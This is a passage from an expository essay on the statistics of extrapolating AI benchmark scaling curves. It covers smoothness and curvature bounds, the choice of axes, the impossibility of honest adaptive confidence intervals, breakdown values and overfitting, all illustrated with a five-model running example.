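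All of these curves are continuous and differentiable, so requiring those properties excludes none of them. Neither property limits how steep the curve can be. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) similarly state in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* that ordinary smoothness conditions are enough to estimate a function within the range of the data, but that estimating it beyond that range is impossible without a further assumption. That assumption can be a formula that holds everywhere, a limit on some property of the function, or knowledge of the mechanism that produces the data.

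### Limits on the slope and on its change

The simplest numerical limit applies to the slope. A function f is *Lipschitz* with constant L if, for any two inputs x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·|x − y|

In other words, the average slope between any two points is at most L in either direction. If L is 0.7 per factor of ten in the running example, the log-odds can change by at most 1.4 between 10^26 and 10^28, so the score at 10^28 must lie between 19.8% and 80.2%. If more compute also never makes the best model worse, the lower limit rises to 50%.

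*Hölder classes* extend this idea to other degrees of smoothness, which a number β measures. For β of at most 1, the condition is |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·|x − y|^β. Setting β = 1 gives the Lipschitz condition. Setting β = 1/2 allows rougher functions, which may begin to rise vertically, as the square root of x does at zero. For β above 1, the condition applies to a derivative instead. If m is the largest whole number below β, the m-th derivative must satisfy

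|f^(m)(x) − f^(m)(y)| ≤ L·|x − y|^(β−m)

When β = 2, the slope itself is Lipschitz with constant M, the curvature bound, so it can change by at most M per unit of x.

A curvature bound limits how far a function can depart from a straight-line continuation. Starting from a point x with slope f′(x), the slope a distance t further on differs from f′(x) by at most M·t. The error of the straight line at distance h is the sum, or integral, of these differences along the way:

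|f(x + h) − f(x) − f′(x)·h| ≤ ∫₀ʰ M·t dt = M·h²/2

A parabola that bends as sharply as M allows reaches this limit, so no one can tighten it without assuming more.

In practice, we have values at separate scales and don't know the slope at the last one. We know only the average slope over the last step, which we can call b. The average slope over the next step is at most b + M, over the one after that at most b + 2M, and so on. After k steps, the function can therefore exceed the straight-line value, b·k, by at most

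M·(1 + 2 + … + k) = M·k(k + 1)/2

and can fall short of it by the same amount. This is more than M·k²/2 because the curve may already have bent during the last observed step, so its slope at the final observation may be up to M/2 above or below b.

The last slope in the running example is 0.7, so the straight-line continuation reaches a log-odds of 1.4, or 80.2%, at 10^28. Because 10^28 is two steps past the last data point, the margin is 3M. The table gives the possible scores for two values of M.

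| Curvature bound M | At 10^27 | At 10^28 | At 10^30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 64.6% to 69.0% | 75.0% to 84.6% | 85.8% to 97.8% |
| 0.3 | 59.9% to 73.1% | 62.2% to 90.9% | 45.0% to 99.7% |

With M = 0.3, the smoothness assumption excludes almost nothing four factors of ten ahead. The margin grows roughly with the square of the distance, so doubling the distance more than triples it here, from 3M (0.9 in log-odds) at 10^28 to 10M (3 in log-odds). The assumption is far more useful between observations. Halfway between two neighbouring models, the curve can depart from the straight line joining them by at most M/8, or 0.04 in log-odds.

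### Taking the limits from the observed range

A forecaster who has no good reason to choose a particular M might assume that the curve will do nothing more extreme in the future than it has done already. Pfister and Bühlmann make this precise by choosing a whole number q and assuming that the curve's q-th derivative, over all inputs, stays between the smallest and largest values it takes within the observed range. With q = 1 the condition limits the slope, and with q = 2 it limits how fast the slope changes.

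Their bounds come from Taylor's theorem, which expresses a function's value at x through its derivatives at another point x₀. For an x to the right of the data, the upper bound is the smallest value, over all x₀ in the observed range, of

f(x₀) + f′(x₀)(x − x₀) + … + f^(q−1)(x₀)·(x − x₀)^(q−1)/(q − 1)! + S·(x − x₀)^q/q!

In Taylor's theorem, every term except the last uses only the function's behaviour at x₀. The last term contains the q-th derivative at some unknown point between x₀ and x, which may lie beyond the data. Pfister and Bühlmann replace that derivative with S, the largest q-th derivative in the observed range. For the lower bound, they use the smallest instead. Every x₀ gives a valid bound, so they keep the tightest, which for the lower bound is the largest. With a single input variable such as compute, the tightest bound usually comes from an x₀ near the edge of the data.

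Their Theorem 1 shows that the bounds are valid, meaning that any function that agrees with f in the observed range, and whose q-th derivative stays within the limits taken from that range, lies between the bounds everywhere. It also shows that if the set of possible inputs is closed and bounded, some functions within those derivative limits come arbitrarily close to the upper bound across the whole set, and others come arbitrarily close to the lower bound. These functions might match f only approximately in the observed range, so the second result is not a full converse of the first, but it suggests that the bounds are about as narrow as the assumption allows. The theorem does not establish whether the assumption is true.

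To apply a simplified version to the running example, we replace derivatives with differences between neighbouring models and start from the last observation. The slopes were 0.4, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7. With q = 1, each of the next two slopes must lie between 0.4 and 0.7, so the log-odds at 10^28 lie between 0.8 and 1.4, which corresponds to a score of 69.0% to 80.2%.

With q = 2, the limits apply to the changes in slope, which were 0.1, −0.1 and 0.3. Starting from the last slope of 0.7, the lowest possible path has slopes of 0.6 and 0.5, and the highest has slopes of 1.0 and 1.3. After these two steps, the log-odds lie between 1.1 and 2.3, a score of 75.0% to 90.9%.

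Neither interval contains the other, since a score of 70% is only in the q = 1 interval and a score of 85% is only in the q = 2 interval. The straight-line forecast of 70.7% is outside the q = 2 interval because the fitted line has a slope of only 0.49, and under the q = 2 assumption the slope cannot drop that quickly. With q = 3, which limits how fast the slope's rate of change can change, the same calculation gives 81.8% to 98.0%, which doesn't overlap with the q = 1 interval.

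The choice of q is therefore a substantial assumption. Choosing q = 1 assumes that the five models already include the steepest and flattest parts of the curve, while choosing q = 2 assumes that they include its sharpest bends in both directions. The five scores provide no evidence for either assumption. All three intervals also exclude the 50% score that would result if the curve went flat right after 10^26, perhaps because developers ran out of new text.

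The intervals move up as q increases because the last step was the steepest, and the higher-order calculations project that increase further. This makes the intervals sensitive to noise. If the last model had scored one standard error lower, with a log-odds of −0.14 instead of 0, the q = 2 interval would have been 66.4% to 81.2%. Estimating the limits from noisy scores is harder, and Pfister and Bühlmann's guarantee for their estimates requires observations that become dense across the observed range.

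Their method does have an advantage over reporting the error of a fitted line. In one simulation, they fitted straight lines to data from a linear and a nonlinear function. The typical errors were almost the same, 0.31 and 0.30, but the line extrapolated well only for the linear function. Their q = 1 intervals were narrow for the linear data and wide for the nonlinear data, because the slope varied more within the nonlinear data. The method is therefore a useful warning when a curve has already bent, but not when it has been straight so far and bends only after the last observation.

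They also propose scoring how serious an extrapolation is by dividing the width of the interval by the standard deviation of the noise. When the score is above 1, they advise caution with any single forecast, since the uncertainty about the function may exceed the noise. In the running example, the score is about 3 with q = 1 and about 7 with q = 2.

The midpoint between the bounds is provably the single-number estimate with the smallest worst-case squared error. Taking the midpoint in log-odds gives 75.0% with q = 1 and 84.6% with q = 2.

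### Smoothness depends on the axes

These calculations used log-odds. A forecaster who applies the same rules to the raw percentages gets quite different answers.

| Assumption | Applied to log-odds | Applied to percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Slope stays within its observed range (q = 1) | 69.0% to 80.2% | 59.8% to 83.6% |
| Change of slope stays within its observed range (q = 2) | 75.0% to 90.9% | 83.7% to 109.5% |

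Many transformations keep scores between 0% and 100%, so the impossible upper limit of 109.5% is not a reason to choose log-odds over the others.

The effect of a change of axis follows from the chain rule. If g converts the old score into a new one without changing the order of the models, the curvature on the new axis is

g′(f)·f″ + g″(f)·(f′)²

A straight line has f″ = 0, but on the new axis its curvature is g″(f)·(f′)², which is zero only where g is straight. The sign of the curvature can also change. Between 10^23 and 10^25, progress slowed when measured in log-odds, with the slope falling from 0.5 to 0.4, but the gain in percentage points per factor of ten rose very slightly.

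Any steadily rising curve becomes a straight line on a suitably stretched vertical axis. The choice of horizontal axis also affects a curve's shape. If growth in training compute slowed, a score that rose steadily with the logarithm of compute would flatten when plotted against date.

Each additional degree of temperature represents the same increase. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI capability has no such scale, because every available measure is related to capability but not identical to it. True capability could therefore be a heavily distorted version of what the benchmark measured. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026) similarly argues against reading slopes and turning points from benchmark scores that lack natural units.

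*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* considers a model that suddenly solves 60 more of the 300 problems in FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. The score rises by 20 percentage points whether the model became much better at mathematics in general or acquired one skill that those 60 problems happened to share. How steep the curve looks therefore depends partly on how many problems the benchmark's designers chose at each level of difficulty.

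The post treats time horizons, AI agents' profits and Elo ratings (which express the chance of winning a game) as partial exceptions. These units have a clearer meaning, but that doesn't determine on which axis the curve should be smooth. Hours, for example, are a natural unit on both a logarithmic and an ordinary axis. Suppose that successive models have time horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. On a logarithmic axis the slope is constant, so the q = 1 rule predicts exactly 32 hours two models later. On an ordinary axis the largest observed gain is 4 hours per model, so the same rule allows at most 16 hours.

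Aguilar and colleagues tested how much the choice of axes can matter. They took the functions x² and 4^(x−1), which are equal at x = 1 and x = 2 and differ by only about 7.5% in between, and added noise to samples from that interval. They fitted straight lines to the samples on log-log axes and on semi-log axes, where only the vertical axis is logarithmic, and extrapolated to x = 10, where the functions reach 100 and about 262,000. When x² was the true function, the average error beyond the data was 3.2% for the log-log line and more than 9,999% for the semi-log line. When the exponential was true, the log-log error was 99.8% and the semi-log error was 12.8%. Within the interval, the wrong choice had an error of about 3% and the right one about 1%, a difference that would be easy to miss with a handful of models.

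The lack of a natural unit most weakens claims about capability in general. A developer who only wants to forecast the score on one benchmark doesn't need such a unit, because the eventual score will show whether the forecast was right. The developer can also choose an axis on which the curves of similar benchmarks have stayed close to straight. Lizka's advice against extending any trend line on an ordinary benchmark seems too strong for this purpose. But the future shape of the curve still depends on the questions left to solve, which in the running example are the 100 out of 200 that the largest model fails. If most of these require the same missing skill, the curve could rise very quickly once models learn it, even if it was smooth while they solved the other questions.

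### Why smoothness within the data does not carry over

The *no-free-lunch theorem* in learning theory also shows that data alone do not justify predictions. If every possible assignment of answers to inputs is equally likely, the answers already observed reveal nothing about the others, and all learning methods do equally well on average on inputs they have not seen. The usual response is that real-world functions tend to be smooth or simple, so nearby inputs have similar outputs, and knowing some values helps to predict others.

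Aguilar and colleagues accept that response for predictions within the observed range, but argue that it does not help beyond that range. They call regularity "local" and extrapolation "global". They compare the sine function with its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial around zero. Both are infinitely differentiable and simple to write down. The two functions typically differ by 0.0016 between −π and π, which is about 0.2% of the sine's typical size, but by about 230 between π and 3π.

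The two problems also have different remedies. Assuming that functions are smooth, or allowing only simple ones, overcomes the no-free-lunch theorem, but it doesn't rule out either the sine or the polynomial. Observations slightly beyond the old range can distinguish those two curves, but they wouldn't help if every answer were independent of every other. If two curves typically differ by d within the old range and separate at a rate r beyond the boundary, their typical difference over a strip of width √3·d/r just past the boundary will also be d. In a simulation by Aguilar and colleagues, testing four candidate models on a thin strip just beyond the training data identified the right one in all 300 trials, compared with 244 for cross-validation within the training data.

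In the running example, one new model at 10^27 would also be more useful than the 100 additional models within the old range. The two curves that differ by c = 0.001 are 0.12 apart at that scale, so a single score with a sampling error of 0.15 would identify the right one 66% of the time, compared with at most 53% for the 100 additional models.

Pfister and Bühlmann's bounds are in some tension with this argument because they do use smoothness to limit extrapolation. Between −π and π, the slope of the sine stays between −1 and 1. If we assume that it does so everywhere, the function must lie between −6.3 and 6.3 at 3π. The polynomial reaches about 796 there, so the assumption excludes it. But no observation between −π and π supports extending the slope limit beyond that range. Aguilar and colleagues are right that smoothness within the data is not enough, and Pfister and Bühlmann's method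 works by assuming something about the region without data.

Knowledge of the mechanism can justify such an assumption. Pfister and Bühlmann give the example of measuring the gravitational constant in a laboratory and using it to calculate the energy needed to launch a rocket. This works far outside the laboratory because the same physical law applies there. They contrast it with predicting a drug's effect on infants from a trial in adults, where nobody fully understands the mechanism.

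Aguilar and colleagues show how a known law can help extrapolation, using data on planets outside the solar system. They fitted models to 1,881 planets that orbit their stars within half the distance between the Earth and the Sun, then predicted the orbital periods of 481 planets further out. Under Kepler's third law, the period is proportional to the 1.5th power of the distance and the −0.5th power of the star's mass. This relation is linear on logarithmic axes, and a linear fit on those axes gave exponents of 1.493 and −0.493 and an average error of 3.8% on the outer planets. A flexible neural network using the untransformed quantities had an error of 6.9% on the inner planets but 79.0% on the outer ones. Giving the network the logarithms lowered its error on the outer planets only to 60.9%, so accurate extrapolation needed a model that continues in a straight line as well as the right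 axes.

A slightly wrong mechanism can be hard to detect. In a synthetic test with periodic functions, Aguilar and colleagues gave a model a frequency 10% too low. Within the training range, its error was 0.004, lower than the 0.008 of a model with the correct frequency. Beyond that range, its error was 0.258, about 30 times that of the correct model but lower than the 0.554 of a model with no information about periodicity. In another version of the test, supplying the correct periodic form for only some of the variables made extrapolation worse than supplying it for none.

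AI benchmarks have no law as reliable as Kepler's. The closest is Fogelson and colleagues' formula, accuracy = exp(−A·T·C^(−α)). If it were exactly true, it would also determine the right axis, because ln(−ln(accuracy)) would be a straight line in ln C. Fitting that line to the five scores gives a forecast of 64.1% at 10^28 instead of 70.7%. But the formula's independence assumption is unrealistic, so we have little reason to trust this axis more than log-odds.

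## Can the smoothness of the curve be estimated from the data?

Measurements can put a lower bound on how much a capability function bends, but not an upper bound. Forecasting requires an upper bound, M, on the curvature, so the forecaster has to get it from somewhere other than the scores.

### A lower limit but no upper limit

With models at equally spaced scales, the natural estimate of curvature is the change in slope from one step to the next, which statisticians call the *second difference*:

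f(x + 1) − 2f(x) + f(x − 1)

For a smooth function, the second difference equals a weighted average of the second derivative f″ between x − 1 and x + 1, with the most weight at x. The maximum of f″ over that range is at least as large as this average. So if the true second difference is 0.3, f″ reaches at least 0.3 somewhere in the range, and any M below 0.3 is too small.

The same reasoning gives no upper limit, because large upward and downward bends can cancel out in the average. In the running example, adding the ripple 0.01·sin²(10πx) to a smooth curve through the five points gives a new curve through the same points, because the ripple is zero at every whole number x. The two curves never differ by more than 0.01 in log-odds, less than a tenth of the smallest sampling error, but the new curve's second derivative reaches about 20. The five scores give no reason to reject the new curve,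 though one could reasonably reject it as unrealistic because of other beliefs about AI models.

Testing models at closer intervals has limited benefit because it makes the curvature estimate noisier. With spacing h, the curvature estimate is the second difference divided by h², so halving the spacing quadruples the estimate's standard error. Keeping the same precision would take 16 times as many questions per model.

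In *Nonparametric Regression, Confidence Regions and Regularization*, Davies, Kovac and Meise (2007) generated noisy data from the function sin(4πt), whose second derivative reaches 157.9, and looked for the least curved function compatible with the data. Its second derivative reached 117.7, which gave a useful lower limit on the true maximum. They then calculated bands using upper limits of 137.8, 157.9 and 315.8 on the second derivative. All three were compatible with the data, even though the lowest is below the true maximum.

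Kolesár and Rothe (2016), in *Inference in Regression Discontinuity Designs with a Discrete Running Variable*, study comparisons between people just above and just below a threshold, such as an age at which a benefit begins. They state that here, too, one can calculate a lower limit on curvature from the data but not an upper one. They use the lower limit to test whether a researcher's chosen bound on curvature is too small to be compatible with the data.

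### Why honest intervals cannot adapt

The statistician Mark Low proved in 1997 that, in general, a confidence interval cannot be both *adaptive* and *honest*. An interval is adaptive if it is narrow when the curve is smooth and wide when it is rough, and honest if it keeps its stated coverage, say 95%, for every function in the assumed class. A forecaster therefore cannot, in general, use an adaptive interval to avoid choosing M without giving up honesty.

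The proof compares a smooth function f with a function g that equals f except for a small bump at the point of interest. Let h be the height of the bump, and let D be the largest difference between the probabilities that f and g give to any possible result. When the data are too noisy to reveal the bump, D is small.

1. If g is the true function, an honest 95% interval contains g's value at that point at least 95% of the time.
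2. If f is the true function, the data look almost the same, so the interval must still contain g's value at least 95% − D of the time.
3. It must also contain f's own value 95% of the time. It therefore contains both values at least 90% − D of the time.
4. The two values are h apart, so the average width of the interval is at least (0.90 − D)·h, even though f is smooth.

Two conditions limit how high a bump in the curve can be and still go undetected. If the k-th derivative cannot exceed M, a bump of width w can have a height h of up to about M·w^k. With n observations spread over the range, about n·w of them fall on the bump, and it goes undetected if n·w·h² is small compared with the variance of the noise. Together, these conditions give a maximum height proportional to n^(−k/(2k+1)), which is the rate in Low's theorem.

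A thousand times as much data therefore makes the best honest interval about 10 times narrower if the forecaster assumes a limit only on the slope (k = 1), and about 16 times narrower if the forecaster assumes a limit on the curvature (k = 2). A forecaster who assumes only a limit on the slope gets the slower improvement even when the true curve is perfectly smooth. Low proved this for estimating a probability density at one point. He also showed that using the data to choose the interval's width, as well as its centre, improves on a fixed width by at most a constant factor.

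Genovese and Wasserman, in *Adaptive Confidence Bands*, extend the result to fitting a curve through noisy points, which is closer to the forecaster's problem. Their bands must contain the whole curve, so the hidden bump could be anywhere, and it is harder to find because a few of the many noisy observations will look like bumps by chance. If the forecaster sets no limit on roughness, the narrowest honest band slowly widens as the number of observations n grows, in proportion to √(log n). Genovese and Wasserman conclude that the greatest roughness one is willing to assume determines the width. They call the resulting widths "essentially arbitrary" because researchers hold such assumptions loosely and can hardly check them.

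*On Adaptive Inference and Confidence Bands* (Hoffmann and Nickl, 2011) identifies exactly which functions prevent a confidence band from being both honest and adaptive. The proof uses such a band to test whether a function has a bump. Suppose that an honest, adaptive 95% band exists and that the true function is either flat or flat with one small bump. The test concludes that there is a bump if any of the bumpy functions fits inside the band. If the function is flat, the band is too narrow to contain both it and a bumpy function, so the test can be wrong only when the band misses the true function. The same is true if there is a bump, because a band that contains the true function then contains a bumpy one. Each error rate is therefore at most 5%, and the two add up to at most 10%.

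But when the bumps are low enough, no test can bring that sum below 100% in large samples, which is no better than ignoring the data. So the band cannot exist. *Adaptive confidence bands in the nonparametric fixed design regression model* (Massé and Meiniel, 2018) extends the argument to curve fitting.

The contradiction disappears if one excludes every rough function that lies too close to a smooth one. Hoffmann and Nickl show that this is necessary and sufficient for adapting between two levels of smoothness. The minimum distance is about the height at which a test can first detect bumps. This distance shrinks as the sample grows, so any particular rough function eventually falls outside the excluded zone. But the forecaster doesn't know how much data that takes, because it depends on the unknown function. Hoffmann and Nickl call a band with only this eventual guarantee "dishonest".

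Good estimates are possible despite these theorems. Some methods come about as close to the true function as its smoothness permits, even when the user doesn't know how smooth it is. But the user cannot tell how close the estimate came. A forecaster's best guess may therefore be excellent, while any margin of error around it still depends on an assumption about smoothness.

### Self-similarity and its price

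One way to make adaptation possible is to assume that coarse and fine features of the curve are related. Giné and Nickl (2010), in *Confidence bands in density estimation*, constructed honest, adaptive bands under an assumption of this kind, which statisticians call *self-similarity*. Suppose that one smooths the function over windows of width 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and measures how much detail each smoothing removes. For a function of smoothness γ, the detail removed at width 2^(−j) must lie between

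b₁·2^(−jγ) and b₂·2^(−jγ)

for all j above some starting value. The upper limit follows from ordinary smoothness. The lower limit is the new part, and it rules out functions that look very smooth at coarse scales but have rough detail at finer ones. One can then measure how quickly detail disappears at scales where the data are informative, and infer the roughness at scales where noise hides it.

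Bull (2011), in *Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions*, shows that a weaker version of this condition is enough. It requires detail of a certain minimum size to appear somewhere in each range of scales from j to ρ·j, where the forecaster chooses ρ. The condition can hardly be weakened further, because if these ranges grow even slightly faster, adaptation over a continuous range of smoothness becomes impossible. Bull argues that it excludes few functions, because a function with randomly drawn detail satisfies it with probability one for some choice of the constants.

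That argument reassures only someone who thinks of the capability function as a random draw of this kind. *Locally Adaptive Confidence Bands* (Patschkowski and Rohde, 2016) points out that applying the condition separately to each part of the range excludes functions with straight or constant pieces, such as a triangular density, which has no detail to measure along its sides. The paper proposes a weaker condition that allows such functions. The exclusion matters for scaling curves because forecasters most often assume a straight line in log-odds.

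Self-similarity also requires a constant, ε, for how much fine detail there must be relative to the maximum that the smoothness class allows. Armstrong (2020), in *Adaptation Bounds for Confidence Bands under Self-Similarity*, proves that an adaptive band must be wider than the best band for known smoothness by a factor proportional to

ε^(−1/(2γ+1))

With γ = 2, making ε ten times smaller to exclude fewer functions makes the band about 1.6 times as wide. More data do not remove this widening. The data also cannot determine ε, because a band that is honest for a small ε needs the full extra width even if the true function satisfies the condition with a larger ε. The forecaster has replaced an assumption about M with one about ε, which is probably harder to judge.

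Genovese and Wasserman relax the guarantee instead. Their band must contain either the true function or a simplified version without isolated spikes too small to detect reliably. Much as many analysts already do, they test simple models before complicated ones, and they centre the band on the simplest model the data do not reject. This is a sensible compromise for describing past scores, but a small bend near 10^26 that the simplified curve leaves out could be the start of a large change by 10^28.

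Assumptions about the curve's shape can also help. Patschkowski and Rohde mention several earlier works that used them to achieve adaptive inference. For AI models, the obvious assumption is that more compute never makes the best available model worse, but this helps mainly with estimating the curve between observations.

### Beyond the last observation

All these theorems concern points inside the range of the data, where more observations would eventually reveal any particular bump. Beyond the last model, the same argument gives a stronger result. Suppose the capability function continues in a straight line after 10^26. Two other functions match it up to 10^26, but then one bends upwards by M at each step and the other bends downwards by M. By 10^28, these two are 6M apart. All three functions give the same probabilities for the observed scores, so D is zero, and an honest 95% interval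 must have an average width of at least 0.9 × 6M, or 5.4M, however many questions the benchmark has.

With M = 0.3, the minimum is 1.62 in log-odds (for example, from 64% to 90%), even if the true function is straight and the scores contain no noise.

Self-similarity does not fix this, because it relates wide features to narrow ones in the same range, while a forecast needs a relation between past bends and future ones. Kolesár and Rothe face a small version of the problem when no observations lie close to their threshold. They note that any value of the effect remains possible, even in very large samples, without restrictions on the function in that gap.

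### What the five scores reveal about M

The second differences in the running example are 0.1, −0.1 and 0.3. Their standard errors follow from the sampling errors of the scores. Because the middle score counts twice, its variance counts four times. For the last second difference, this gives

√(0.16² + 4 × 0.15² + 0.14²) ≈ 0.37

The estimate of 0.3 is less than one standard error from zero. The other two have standard errors of about 0.47 and 0.40, so if the true function were exactly straight, noise alone would typically produce larger second differences than those observed. The data are compatible with M = 0, and the lower limit is uninformative.

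The standard error falls with the square root of the number of questions, so it would take about 1,200 questions for 0.3 to equal two standard errors. The test should be somewhat stricter because 0.3 is the largest of three values, but if all the models answer the same questions, some of their errors cancel and fewer questions are needed. With 20,000 questions and the same log-odds, the standard error would be 0.037 and the one-sided 95% lower limit on M would be about 0.24, but the forecaster would still have no upper limit on M.

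Kolesár and Rothe suggest a way of turning a belief about the curve into a value of M. Between neighbouring models, the curve can depart from a straight line by at most M/8. This limit grows with the square of the distance between the models, so the middle one of three models can be at most M/2 away from the line joining the outer two. A forecaster who chooses M = 0.1 therefore assumes that the middle model is within 0.05 log-odds of that line, or about one percentage point near 50% accuracy. Choosing M = 0.3 allows almost four points. The forecaster can compare these distances with the curves of similar benchmarks, if there is good reason to think that the new benchmark will behave like them.

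### Reporting the forecast for a range of M

The data cannot determine M, so it is best to show how the forecast depends on M. For a curve that continues from the last observed slope, the forecast at 10^28 is 1.4 ± 3M in log-odds, as calculated earlier.

That range treats the scores as exact. Armstrong and Kolesár (2016), in *Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression*, show how to include noise. Suppose an estimate has standard error s, and the largest error that bending could cause, given M, is b. The honest interval is

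estimate ± c(b/s)·s

where c(t) is the number that the absolute value of a normal variable with mean t and standard deviation 1 stays below 95% of the time. When b is zero, c is the usual 1.96. For the common case they recommend, b is half of s and c rises to 2.18. Simply adding b to the usual margin would give 2.46 standard errors, which is wider than necessary because the error from bending cannot be upwards and downwards at once.

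For the continuation at the last slope, b is 3M, and s is 0.52 with 200 questions and 0.21 with 1,200. The table assumes that adding questions does not change the log-odds.

| Curvature bound M | 200 questions | 1,200 questions | Exact scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.4% to 91.8% | 72.8% to 86.0% | 80.2% |
| 0.1 | 55.8% to 92.9% | 67.9% to 88.6% | 75.0% to 84.6% |
| 0.3 | 41.2% to 95.9% | 53.8% to 93.4% | 62.2% to 90.9% |

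With 200 questions, noise matters more than the choice between M = 0 and M = 0.1, partly because the estimate uses only the last two models. A straight line through the last three has a smaller standard error, 0.33, but curvature can bias it by up to 4.2M. With M = 0.1, the three-model line gives a narrower interval in log-odds, from 52.4% to 88.1%. With M = 0.3, the two-model estimate is slightly better. Choosing whichever interval is narrower preserves the stated coverage, because the width depends on M and the noise, not on whether the forecast is high or low.

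Armstrong and Kolesár stress that a method that seems to need no M uses one implicitly. *Local Asymptotic Power of Honest Confidence Intervals* (2026) also treats the impossibility of learning the smoothness bound from the data as fundamental. Armstrong and Kolesár offer a rule of thumb for setting M from the data, but the coverage of the resulting intervals depends on further assumptions about the function.

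The usual 95% interval around a fitted straight line assumes M = 0. For the five-model line, it runs from about 61% to 79%. Suppose the true slope instead increases by 0.1 at every step, so that the log-odds are −2.0, −1.65, −1.2, −0.65 and 0.0. No observed score differs from these values by more than 0.1, which is well within the noise. This curve reaches 83.2% at 10^28, outside the interval. If it were the true curve, intervals calculated this way from repeated samples would contain the correct score only about 11% of the time.

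In their own example, Armstrong and Kolesár reanalysed a study that had found a large effect on child mortality from helping US counties apply for funding from Head Start, a preschool programme. When they set an explicit bound on the curvature of the underlying relation, the uncertainty was much larger than the original study had reported, unless they assumed that the relation was almost linear.

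### Breakdown values

The other source of this approach is a method for evaluating economic policies. Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, consider studies that compare a group affected by a policy with a group that is not. Such studies usually assume that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the policy. If δ_t is the difference in trends that would have existed anyway, researchers can observe it before the policy begins but have to extrapolate it afterwards. Rambachan and Roth replace the assumption that it is zero with a limit on how much its slope can change:

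|(δ_(t+1) − δ_t) − (δ_t − δ_(t−1))| ≤ M

This is the same limit on second differences as in the running example, and M = 0 again means a straight line. They call the uncertainty that more precise data would not remove "identification uncertainty". They recommend reporting results for several values of M, so that readers can see which assumptions each conclusion requires.

The *breakdown value* is the smallest M at which a conclusion no longer follows. *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (2025) credits the term to Rambachan and Roth and notes that other researchers speak of "robustness values". In the running example, suppose that a developer plans to add safeguards only if the model at 10^28 could score 90% or more. A score of 90% is a log-odds of 2.20, so the conclusion that the model will stay below it requires

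1.4 + 3M < 2.20

The breakdown value is about 0.27. The largest second difference observed so far is 0.3, so the conclusion fails if the curve bends upwards as sharply in each of the next two steps as it seems to have in the last one. The breakdown value depends on the conclusion, and is about 0.18 for the conclusion that the model will score at least 70%.

Noise lowers the breakdown value further. With 200 questions and the line through the last three models, the 95% interval reaches 90% when M is about 0.15. With the two-model continuation, the interval passes 90% even at M = 0.

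Rambachan and Roth also offer a version for researchers who have no particular M in mind. It limits future changes of slope to a multiple, M̄, of the largest past one. In the running example, M̄ = 1 gives M = 0.3. This allows downward bends as sharp as the sharpest upward one, unlike the q = 2 bounds in the previous section. The breakdown value for "below 90%" becomes an M̄ of 0.27/0.3, or about 0.9. The assumption is easier to discuss in this form, since people can argue about whether future bends will be larger than past ones without agreeing on units. But it is no safer, because the largest past bend is an estimate of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.37.

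None of the works discussed in this section applies these methods to AI benchmarks. The calculations would apply to benchmarks too, since both problems require extending a noisy trend beyond the data, but knowledge of which values of M are plausible in economics would not. An economist may know why the difference between two regions should change slowly, for example because it comes from long-run changes in the labour supply. A benchmark forecaster would need a comparable reason to expect that the log-odds will not bend by 0.27 per factor of ten, and the five scores do not provide one.

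## How does the complexity of the fitted model affect the forecast?

A flexible formula fits past scores at least as well as any simpler formula that is a special case of it, but its forecast can be far worse. The table shows this for the running example, with polynomials of increasing degree fitted to the five log-odds by least squares. The last column is calculated assuming that the polynomial in each row is the right form.

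| Adjustable numbers | Typical miss at the five models (log-odds) | Forecast at 10^28 | Standard error from noise (log-odds) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (line) | 0.07 | 70.7% | 0.22 | 61% to 79% |
| 3 (parabola) | 0.04 | 79.9% | 0.64 | 53% to 93% |
| 4 (cubic) | 0.03 | 90.2% | 2.3 | 10% to 99.9% |
| 5 (quartic) | 0 | 99.9% | 10.7 | 0% to 100% |

The line fits within measurement noise, so the closer fit of the other polynomials is no evidence for their extra terms. Those terms still raise the forecast by 29 percentage points, because they grow much faster outside the range of the data than within it. The fifth adjustable number changes the fitted log-odds by at most 0.05 at the five models, but by 4.7 at 10^28.

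Flexible formulas also amplify noise. The quartic's forecast is a weighted sum of the five observed log-odds, with weights of 5, −24, 45, −40 and 15. If the model at 10^24 had scored one standard error lower, the forecast would drop from 99.9% to 42.6%. The line's weights are −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, so the same change would lower its forecast by less than one percentage point.

But a formula that is too simple gives a biased forecast with a misleadingly narrow interval. If the slope rises by 0.1 at every step, as in the previous section, the line's interval usually misses the correct score. Such a curve is a parabola, so the three-parameter fit would restore 95% coverage, but its interval would be nearly three times as wide in log-odds. The forecaster cannot determine from the five scores whether the better coverage justifies the wider interval.

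### Measuring complexity

The number of parameters is only a rough measure of complexity, because a formula with one parameter can be extremely flexible. The curve sin(ωx) has only ω to adjust, but with a large enough ω it can rise and fall in any pattern over a suitably chosen set of points.

Learning theory measures flexibility more directly. For a class of yes/no rules, the *VC dimension* (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the largest number of points on which the rules can produce every possible combination of answers. The *pseudo-dimension* extends this to curves. It is the largest n for which we can choose n scales, and a threshold at each, so that the class contains a curve for each of the 2^n patterns of lying above or below the thresholds. It is 2 for straight lines, because they cannot produce all eight patterns for any choice of three scales and thresholds. It is p for polynomials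 with p coefficients, and infinite for the sine curves.

Converting log-odds to percentages does not change the pseudo-dimension, because a curve above a threshold stays above it when both are converted. The pseudo-dimension therefore cannot measure how much a forecast depends on the choice of axis.

A forecaster may also want to discourage bends without forbidding them, for example by fitting a parabola with a penalty on curvature. *Effective degrees of freedom* measure how closely such a fit follows the data. They are the sum, over all observations, of how far the fitted value moves when the observed value moves by one unit. For the line in the running example, the five amounts are 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, which add up to 2. If the penalty on the parabola is just strong enough to halve its quadratic term, the fit has 2.5 effective degrees of freedom, and its forecast at 10^28 is 75.6%,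 between those of the line and the full parabola.

These measures matter in learning theory because they limit how much worse a fitted formula can do on new data. For errors between 0 and 1, a typical *generalisation bound* has the form

expected error ≤ average observed error + c·√((d + ln(1/δ))/n)

where d is the VC or pseudo-dimension, n is the number of observations and c is a constant. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. With five models and a straight line, √(d/n) is already 0.63, so the bound would be useless even for interpolation.

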